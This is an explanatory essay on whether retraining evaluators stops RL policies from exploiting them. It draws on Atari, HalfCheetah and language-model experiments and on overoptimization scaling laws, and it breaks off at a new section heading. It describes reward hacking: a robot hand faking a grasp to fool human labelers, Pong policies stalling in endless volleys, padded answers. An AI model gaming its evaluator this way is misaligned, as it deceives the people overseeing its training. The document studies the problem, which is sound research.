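# Frozen and retrained evaluators: does retraining stop a policy from exploiting its judge?

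## Evaluators, exploits and the argument for retraining

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the system in training the policy. Depending on the task, a policy chooses moves in a board game, joystick actions in a video game or words in an answer. The evaluator is whatever supplies the score during training.

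An Atari game keeps its own score, and the rules of Go determine a winner. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that most real tasks, from answering emails to running a business, have no built-in score, because the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. That person could in principle score every attempt. But reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human scoring on that scale prohibitively expensive. Developers therefore use a cheaper substitute for the human scorer.

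The stand-in takes several forms. A value network is a neural network that estimates how likely a player is to win from a given position in a game. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons which of two behaviors they prefer, and its output then serves as the reward. An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer and grades it. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, are also stand-ins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups them with the others because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

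All of these evaluators approximate some standard imperfectly. An exploit is behavior that the evaluator scores highly although it is bad by that standard. For example, if the longer answers in the comparison data tend to be the better ones, a reward model can end up rewarding length itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report language models that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This can happen without the model intending to fool the evaluator, because the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever scores well, including padding.

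### How a reward model gets its scores

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare two behaviors more consistently than they put a number on one, so reward models usually learn from pairs. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

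Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points give 88%, and five points give more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made in the comparisons as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimizing the sum, over all compared pairs, of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

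Only differences between scores matter in this fit, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding ten to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a reward of 9 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of the alternatives. The sum also includes only pairs that somebody compared. The score of an answer unlike any in those pairs depends on how the network happens to generalize, and the fit does not check that score. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the trouble with reward models to scarce feedback and to the inaccurate values the network assigns to inputs it never saw in training.

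### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose a committee chooses among three projects, each truly worth zero, by picking the one with the highest estimate. The estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so the committee should expect its chosen project to fall short of its estimate by that much. With a hundred such projects, the expected shortfall is about 2.5. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that selection produces it even when every estimate is unbiased. A policy in training selects among far more than a hundred possible answers.

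Random error of this sort wastes effort but does not by itself lower expected quality. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the evaluator's score equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true value then rises with the score, at a rate equal to the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the score. If noise and true values vary equally, each extra point of score adds half a point of true value on average.

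In practice, answer quality does fall. Researchers study this by using a large fixed reward model in place of human judges and training a smaller network to imitate its labels. The smaller network's score is called the proxy reward, and the large model's score is called the gold reward. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range of the evaluator's training data. For example, longer answers may tend to be better within that data, but not at lengths beyond those it covers.

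Training itself moves the policy out of that range. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure for language models. People compare answers from the starting model, a reward model learns from those comparisons, and reinforcement learning then changes the starting model. At the first update, the policy's answers look just like the ones the reward model learned from, but they become less similar as training continues. Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers does not fix this. Ackermann and colleagues show that if the reward model cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, the best possible fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data.

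The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to it from the reward to limit that movement. Coverage is how well the evaluator's training data includes the behaviors that the policy will come to produce. With good coverage, a frozen evaluator may be enough. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that a frozen reward model sufficed where the early data already captured the true reward, and that training collapsed into exploitation where they did not.

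### Three answers and one bad score

A question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true values 7, 5 and 2. A frozen evaluator, one whose parameters do not change while the policy trains against it, scores them 6.8, 5.1 and 9. The policy learns to give whichever answer scores highest. The table shows which answer the policy picks before anyone labels C, after an accurate label of 2, and after a label of 8 from a labeler fooled by the answer. For simplicity, retraining sets the evaluator's score for C to the label and leaves its other scores unchanged.

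| Answer | True value | Frozen evaluator | After an honest label on C | After a fooled label on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| B | 5 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| The policy picks | | C | A | C |

The frozen evaluator's errors on A and B are only 0.2 and 0.1, and it ranks them correctly, so it would get a perfect score on a test set of such answers. The policy still ends up with C, the worst of the three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator's scores imply a 90% chance that a person would prefer C to A, while the true values imply less than 1%.

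An honest label fixes this at once. The fooled label reduces the evaluator's error on C from 7 to 6, but 8 is still more than 6.8, so the policy does not change. More labels from the same person would change nothing. The evaluator now agrees perfectly with its label source, meaning whatever supplies the judgments developers use to retrain it, so no check against those labels would reveal a problem.

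This happens with real labelers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people judging the video approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This improved the label source; another round of comparisons from the same view would presumably have rewarded the same trick.

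### Fresh data and an updated evaluator

The word "online", common in discussions of retraining, covers two separate choices. One is whether the policy learns from fresh samples of its own current behavior or from a stored dataset. The other is whether the evaluator changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) calls a method online if it samples from the policy being trained. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reserves the word for methods that collect new preference data during training.

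A method can be online in the sense that it trains on fresh samples while its evaluator stays frozen. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared such a method with one that learns from a stored dataset, and noted that both rely on the same fixed set of human comparisons. Fresh samples gave better results, but both methods eventually overoptimized. The comparison gives evidence about sampling but doesn't test retraining. In the toy example, the policy could generate answer C afresh a million times, and the frozen evaluator would give it a 9 each time.

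As for the evaluator, developers have three options. They can freeze it, as the standard language-model procedure does.

They can retrain it between rounds, a practice known as iterated RLHF, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) sets out the loop: train the best policy available, have crowd-workers compare its answers, mix the new comparisons with the old ones, train new reward models on the mixture, and train new policies against those. (The paper calls this "online" too, and warns that the usage is unconventional.)

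Researchers can instead update the evaluator during training. In Christiano and colleagues' system, three processes run side by side: the policy acts and learns, people compare clips of one or two seconds, and the reward model keeps refitting to all the comparisons so far. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) retrained its reward model 19 times over two million training episodes, and paused the policy whenever human labels fell behind schedule. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ties the two models most closely, updating the reward model after every policy update. People could not label answers that quickly, so an automatic checker for mathematics picks out correct answers, and a second language model turns them into wrong ones for contrast. The checker is a usable source of labels because it rarely approves a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360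 answers it accepted were right, although it also rejected more than a third of the correct ones.

An evaluator can be retrained without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to retrain after every policy update and expensive to collect new human comparisons, so they retrain in stages on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. This makes better use of existing judgments, but it cannot supply a judgment on an answer missing from them, so it would not help with answer C if C was never compared.

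### The argument and its premises

The main argument for retraining is that a policy must produce an exploit to gain score from it, and people can inspect whatever the policy produces. Leike and colleagues argued that nobody can correct the loopholes a policy discovers in a frozen reward model, whereas a user who gives feedback during training can spot and correct attempts to hack the reward. Christiano and colleagues had drawn the same lesson from Atari games, where policies went wrong when trained against a reward model fitted only to early comparisons. Leike and colleagues thought better reward models could solve such gaming in principle, but called the uncertainty over whether this works in practice possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

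The argument needs four premises, and the sections that follow test them against experiments in Atari, Go and language models.

1. *The exploit appears in the data that get labeled.* People see very little of what a policy does: in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, less than 1% of its interactions. Their system also chose clips for comparison by looking for disagreement among several reward models, so an exploit that fooled all of them alike would get no priority. And the feedback is only ever reactive, as Leike and colleagues stress. Somebody can label an exploit after it has happened, which is too late if the behavior does serious damage the first time.

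2. *The label source judges the exploit correctly.* The robot hand and the fooled label of 8 are failures of this premise. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between people's labels and their actual intent as a separate source of overoptimization, one that their own experiments leave out. A grounded outcome, meaning a result fixed by something other than an opinion of the behavior, such as who won a game under its rules, avoids much of the difficulty where one exists. Where the signal itself is corrupt, updating can be worse than freezing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning* had to freeze its reward model for this reason, since a live one would simply have learned the bonus that the environment paid for cheating.

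3. *The evaluator learns the lesson and keeps it.* The toy evaluator changes one score and leaves the rest alone. A neural network does not work like that. A label on one padded answer may lower the score of that answer and hardly touch its near-copies, or it may lower the score of every long answer, including the good ones. Later training can also undo the correction, which is a reason to refit on all the comparisons collected so far, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did, and not only on the latest batch.

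4. *Further training can move the policy off the exploit before new ones replace it.* Add a fourth answer, D, with a true value of 1 and a score of 7.5, which nobody has labeled. Once an honest label brings C down to 2, D has the highest score and the policy moves there. Another round repairs D. Retraining wins if the supply of such answers runs out, or if the labels arrive faster than the policy reaches the next one, and for a language model the supply is enormous. Wang and colleagues are pessimistic on this point: they argue that an evaluator and a policy that keep adapting to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

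## Frozen learned rewards in Atari

The contrast between frozen and retrained evaluators goes back to two sets of Atari experiments that overlapping teams at OpenAI and DeepMind ran in 2017 and 2018. The researchers blacked out the game score on the screen, trained the policy on a learned reward instead, and used the real score to check what the policy had learned.

### Labels gathered only at the start

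Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected comparisons and refitted the reward model at the same time. Sometimes a person compared the clips, but more often an oracle did. The oracle was a program that read the hidden game score and picked whichever clip earned more points.

In the Atari runs, the first 500 comparisons showed an untrained policy playing. More labels were added at a decreasing rate, up to a total of 5,500. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behavior still influenced it as the total grew.

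The team then removed one component at a time to see which ones mattered. In one variant, the oracle made all its comparisons at the start of training. With about the same number of labels, the policies did poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth and score when the other misses, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They settled into very long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

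Christiano and colleagues blamed the changing mix of situations that a policy meets as it learns. In Pong, for example, an untrained player misses nearly every ball, so clips of its play presumably contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model fitted to those clips can learn that missing is bad while learning next to nothing about scoring. Under that reward, an endless volley is about the best a policy can do. That is still better than a 21–0 defeat by the game's own score, but the reward gave the policy little incentive to score, and there were no new labels to correct this.

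This variant is a harsh test of a frozen evaluator, because the reward model was trained only on beginners' play. It doesn't show what happens when developers freeze a reward model whose training included good play.

### Freezing a finished reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran that test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Six were Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. They chose the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because a policy has to explore a long way in them before it gets any reward.

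For each game, an expert player recorded three to nine episodes, and the policy began by imitating them. Training then ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, or 50 million steps in total, with each step covering four frames of the game. The reward model stayed fixed during each round. After the round, the annotator compared random clips from the latest play, and the reward model trained further on all the comparisons so far. The largest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the first round, and the others had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so even with 6,800 comparisons the annotator saw at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the run.

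With about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in Pong and Enduro the policy became better than the expert.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run with the full set of labels in each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step, while the original had trained on a reward that kept changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. In those games, the predicted reward climbed steeply during training while the true score collapsed.

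The loopholes probably come partly from how the comparisons work. Each comparison shows the reward model which 1.7-second clip contained more points, but not when in the clip they were earned. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward generally tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps but more coarsely over 25, and they say that policies can exploit this in games where the reward model gets the timing slightly wrong. For instance, if the model gave a small reward for the moments just before a character picks up a key, a policy could earn more by hovering next to the key than by taking it. The comparisons also leave out how much the scores differ, since an oracle gives the same label to 10 points against 11 as to 10 against 100.

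Hero is the most instructive of the three failures. Leike and colleagues list it among the games where the learned reward matched the true score well. But they checked this using play from the policy trained alongside the reward model, and the new policy later found behavior that the check had not covered.

### How later labels closed the loopholes

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and they concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari. They reason that once an exploit takes up a noticeable share of the policy's play, it appears in the sampled clips and the annotator can rate it poorly.

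How fast this can happen depends on the labeling schedule, which works out at roughly 50 comparisons after each of the earliest rounds and about 5 after each of the last ones. Five comparisons contain ten clips. An exploit that fills half of the policy's play will appear in about five of them, so it will enter the reward model's training data within a single round. One that fills 1% of play will appear in about one round in ten, or about once every million steps. Because clips are sampled at random, a rare exploit can last for a long time.

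If neither clip contains any points, the oracle declares a tie. Training on a tie pulls the predicted rewards of the two clips together, which removes the exploit's advantage over ordinary play. Ties are very common in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where most clips contain no points. That makes learning slow in those games, but it also means that a policy that earns predicted reward without scoring will eventually have a clip labeled a tie.

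Online training did not prevent exploitation entirely, because the correction comes only after the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. This also happened in the frozen runs, but with online training the policy recovered. Slower labeling gives the policy more time to exploit an error. The oracle gave labels after every round, but human annotators labeled clips about every six hours, or once in twelve rounds, which left the policy around 1.2 million steps before new labels could correct the reward model.

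### An oracle that cannot be fooled

Most of the labels in these experiments came from the oracle, a program that reads the true score. The frozen models were almost certainly trained on oracle labels, because Ibarz and colleagues picked them from the best of several runs and had only one run per setting with human labels. Labels based on the true score cannot reward an exploit as good play, so they guaranteed the second premise of the argument for retraining, that the label source judges the exploit correctly.

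In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published, one referee feared that the oracle was just helping the policy to reconstruct the game's own reward, and another questioned whether it was a reasonable stand-in for a person. The paper's appendix partly answers them by reporting that the oracle gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's experience. This bears on how much information the labels carried, but not on whether people would have judged the exploits correctly.

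The runs with human annotators suggest that people sometimes reward behavior that does not raise the score. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no background in reinforcement learning and told them to judge only what happened in the clip. Scores were clearly lower than with the oracle in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this so well that the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. They also favored clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The researchers had hoped this would help in the hard games, but it produced what they call "reward pits", where the policy repeated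 the same fruitless behavior.

All of this happened with fresh labels arriving throughout training. Dropping the ball for an easy hit is an exploit by the game's score, but it may be close to what the contractors wanted, in which case more of their labels would only confirm it. The claim that persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen rewards therefore depends on leaving these cases out. That is defensible if the standard is what the contractors wanted, but hard to defend if it is the game's score.

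Ordinary labeling mistakes mattered less. The contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the oracle similar error rates, performance hardly dropped in most games, but it dropped badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

Human shaping can also help. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the policy trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score. But nobody knew in advance which games would benefit.

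### Stopping the labels and replacing the policy

The frozen test stopped the supply of new labels and also replaced the policy that had trained alongside the reward model with a new one. Either change could cause a failure. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the second change in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They noted that the Atari test had taken up only half a page and had not examined what makes such failures more or less likely.

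Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run forward. The reward model always learned from 2,000 comparisons, but they varied how long the original policy trained while the labels came in, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. At each setting they learned ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new policies on each. When the original policies trained for longer, they performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

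McKinney and colleagues suspect that the original policy's success caused the failure. A policy that trains for longer between labels gets good sooner, so most of the clips show good play. The reward model then has few labels on the mediocre play that every new policy must pass through, and guides it poorly there. If that is what happened in Atari, the failure came less from a strong policy exploiting loopholes than from a reward model that had forgotten, or never learned, how to score weak play.

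This explanation may be incomplete. The reward model in the Atari test had 500 labels from the start of training and kept all of them. The plotted policies' scores also fell as the predicted reward rose, which looks much more like an exploit than a failure to start improving. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two failures are the same phenomenon, and the effect of longer training did not appear in their simple grid world.

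Experiments in a different grid world suggested another cause. The world had two rooms, and the policy earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes assigned it high rewards in error. New policies trained on a single frozen reward network were erratic, and many earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five networks instead, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The networks tended to make different errors, so averaging reduced the false rewards. Ibarz and colleagues used one network instead of averaging several as Christiano and colleagues had, so averaging might have prevented some of the collapse in Atari without any extra labels.

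Choosing the best run does not guarantee a good reward model either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world in which a learned reward differed significantly from the true one, yet policies trained on the two earned almost identical returns. A reward model can be accurate enough to guide one policy in one setting but badly wrong elsewhere.

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the collapse for one run per game. That same year, Leike and colleagues, whose group included several people from both Atari teams, called the experiments preliminary.

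### No penalty for drifting

Neither team used a KL penalty, the usual way to keep a language model close to its starting point. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues gave the policy a small bonus for varying its actions, which encourages randomness but doesn't keep the policy close to an earlier one. Their robot experiments used an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy, but many small updates can still change it a lot.

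Ibarz and colleagues trained with an objective that combined a standard reinforcement-learning term, a penalty on large network weights, and a term that kept the expert's action rated above the alternatives by a fixed margin in every recorded situation. This last term acted as a kind of anchor, keeping the policy close to the expert in those situations, but it had no direct effect elsewhere. When they gradually removed it, scores rose in Enduro, where the expert had played poorly, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

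Ibarz and colleagues do not say whether the policies trained on frozen rewards kept this anchor. Its absence could explain low scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where policies without demonstrations made no progress from preference labels alone, even with the reward model updating. But the frozen runs reached respectable scores before they plummeted, which policies without demonstrations probably would not have done. If the anchor was in place, it did not prevent the collapse.

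### Frozen rewards that held up

Some frozen rewards worked well in Atari. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learned a reward from twelve recorded games and never updated it. The games were ranked from worst to best, which gives only 66 comparisons. Policies trained on this reward outscored the best recorded game in seven of eight titles and more than doubled its score in four.

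Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments on seven of those games, which allows a rough comparison. The last column shows how the same demonstration-based algorithm scored when it trained on the real game score.

| Game | Frozen reward, 66 comparisons (Brown and colleagues) | Reward updated online, 6,800 labels (Ibarz and colleagues) | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,336 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
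| Breakout | 221 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 587 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 0 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Pong | −2 | 19 | 11 |
| Q\*bert | 32,346 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 500 | 12,400 |

The frozen reward does better in three games and the updated one in four. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms and very different recordings. In Breakout, for example, the expert's games seem to have held the online policy back. Still, a frozen reward can clearly work in Atari.

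The recordings may explain much of the success. Brown and colleagues took them from successive stages of a policy's training, so they ranged from poor to somewhat better play. The reward model was therefore trained on the range of play that a new policy would pass through, the kind of coverage McKinney and colleagues found missing in their worst cases. Training was also shorter, at 50 million frames against Ibarz and colleagues' 200 million, which gave the policy less time to find errors in the reward model.

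Luck also helped in Q\*bert. The learned reward tracked the real score poorly when play was better than in the recorded games, but the policy still scored highly because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of those games.

In Pong the frozen reward favored long games with no clear winner, much like the volleys that Christiano and colleagues saw two years earlier. In Hero the policy scored nothing. The learned reward was probably at fault, because the recordings for Hero came from a policy that the same learning algorithm had trained on the real score, and the best of them reached 13,235 points. A policy trained on a frozen reward from human novices' recordings also scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, but that game is so hard to explore that the reward may not be to blame.

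Freezing worked better in a more recent test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward function and uses feedback to learn an additive correction. Citing the failures that McKinney and colleagues had found, the researchers then froze the corrected reward and trained new policies on it from different random starting points. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and pandemic response, and longer training even improved them in the pandemic simulation. However, whether the reward stayed valid under longer training could depend on how long the policy had trained during the repair, and the paper recommends training a new policy on a repaired reward for the same number of steps as the repair used.

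## How much optimization a frozen reward model can take

In Atari, training collapsed with some frozen rewards, while others trained good policies for as long as the runs lasted. Language model researchers have since measured how far a policy can train against a frozen reward model before its answers get worse. These measurements matter because freezing has practical advantages.

### Why freeze an evaluator at all

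A frozen reward model gives the policy a steady target. If the reward model changes between rounds, an answer that scored well before may now score badly, and the policy spends part of its training unlearning that answer.

Freezing also keeps scores comparable. Only differences between scores from the same reward model are meaningful, so a reward curve that spans two reward models may rise just because the scale shifted. With one frozen model, a developer can compare the policy's scores at step 100 and step 1,000.

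A frozen evaluator is also cheaper and easier to audit. One batch of human comparisons is enough for the whole run, and a team can test the evaluator once for known weaknesses, such as rewarding padding, instead of repeating the audit after each retraining. Freezing the evaluator prevents it from learning from bad labels added during the run. Adam Gleave's post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that a system that learns online gives an attacker influence over its training data. But an audit covers only the answers that the auditors thought to try, and the policy will produce others during training.

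Some recent evidence favors freezing. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems with a frozen critic as the reward. The critic is a network that estimates whether a solution will turn out correct. In one version, the policy peaked at 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, a hard school competition, against 25.0% for a baseline policy trained on checked answers. In another version, it peaked at 25.7% on the AIME and slightly below the baseline on an easier competition. The researchers also applied the critic to solutions from successive stages of training. Its ability to rank correct solutions above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps, and the steepest decline was 0.006 per 100 steps on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That result covers only the runs they classed as healthy, and 310 steps is a short test.

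### A large model in place of the judges

Paying people to judge a policy's answers at every stage of training would be very expensive, because small differences in quality take many judgments to detect. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 comparisons, it scored two answers to the same prompt and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then froze each proxy and optimized a policy against it. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

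The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected, so the policy's parameters don't change. The KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the original policy's is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

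Both methods eventually led to overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the evaluator's errors then lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

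### Where the curve peaks

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope is zero. Differentiating d(α − β log d) gives

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1, and d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting this back gives a peak gold reward of βd*. The gold reward returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak distance, and the policy is then no better than when training began. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

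Take α = 1 and β = 0.5, numbers chosen purely for illustration. The peak falls at d = e, or about 2.72.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early, and the top is fairly flat. This holds for any α and β, because the formula can be written as R = βd* · x(1 − log x), where x is the distance as a fraction of the peak distance d*. A policy that stops at a quarter of the best KL divergence (x = 0.5) gets 85% of the peak reward, while one that overshoots to four times the best KL divergence (x = 2) gets 61%. Stopping early is therefore safer than overshooting when a developer is unsure where the peak lies.

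The formula's slope becomes infinite close to the starting point, and Gao and colleagues say the formula probably doesn't hold there. They kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope made worse predictions at larger distances or needed an extra constant.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can take more optimization. With reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustrative example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20 and raises the peak reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

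More comparisons also improved reward models of every size, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, all of them did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect on the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is limited evidence that stronger policies exploit a frozen evaluator no more than weaker ones do, because the researchers tested only two sizes and thought neither model could deliberately manipulate its evaluator. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

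Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning how far the policy may move, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies, for large n, about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so even a perfect reading of the data can do no more than pick out the best of those. Choosing the best of n answers also uses about log n nats, which gives the limit in terms of K. The lower of the two limits applies.

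Where data is the limit, the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In practice only some are relevant, and Aouad and colleagues write p for the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. They recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), which is 6.9 nats for an illustrative 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01. A smaller budget leaves improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule gives an order of magnitude at best.

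The team tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

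This has two limits as a stopping rule. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so a budget in nats that suits one method does not carry over to the other. The theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs to compare without knowing anything about the answers' quality. Retraining deliberately breaks that assumption by sending people the answers that the current policy prefers, so the ceiling, which applies to data gathered in advance, may not apply to retraining. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive data collection for future work.

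### Removing the reward model does not remove the problem

Some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. It trains no separate reward model, so there may seem to be no evaluator to exploit. A commenter under Gleave's post argued in 2023 that DPO should completely resolve worries about reward models that fail under optimization.

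Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found that performance rose with the KL budget and then dropped. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones. With loose constraints, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once, and the largest was more resistant.

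Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the result is weak evidence for that particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers missing from the data. Suppose a question has three possible answers. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody compares the third. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two then satisfies DPO's training objective, but so does a policy that always gives the third. A fixed set of comparisons is in effect a frozen evaluator, and it puts almost no constraint on how the policy treats answers it doesn't cover.

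This also weakens the case for auditing an evaluator only once. Any DPO-trained model implies a score for each answer, and the researchers checked how often those scores ranked pairs correctly. Among models of the same size, ranking accuracy showed no relation to the quality of the policy. Gao and colleagues had found some weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, but when the policy and the evaluator are the same network, doing well on held-out pairs seems to be little guarantee of a good policy.

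### Penalties and stopping early

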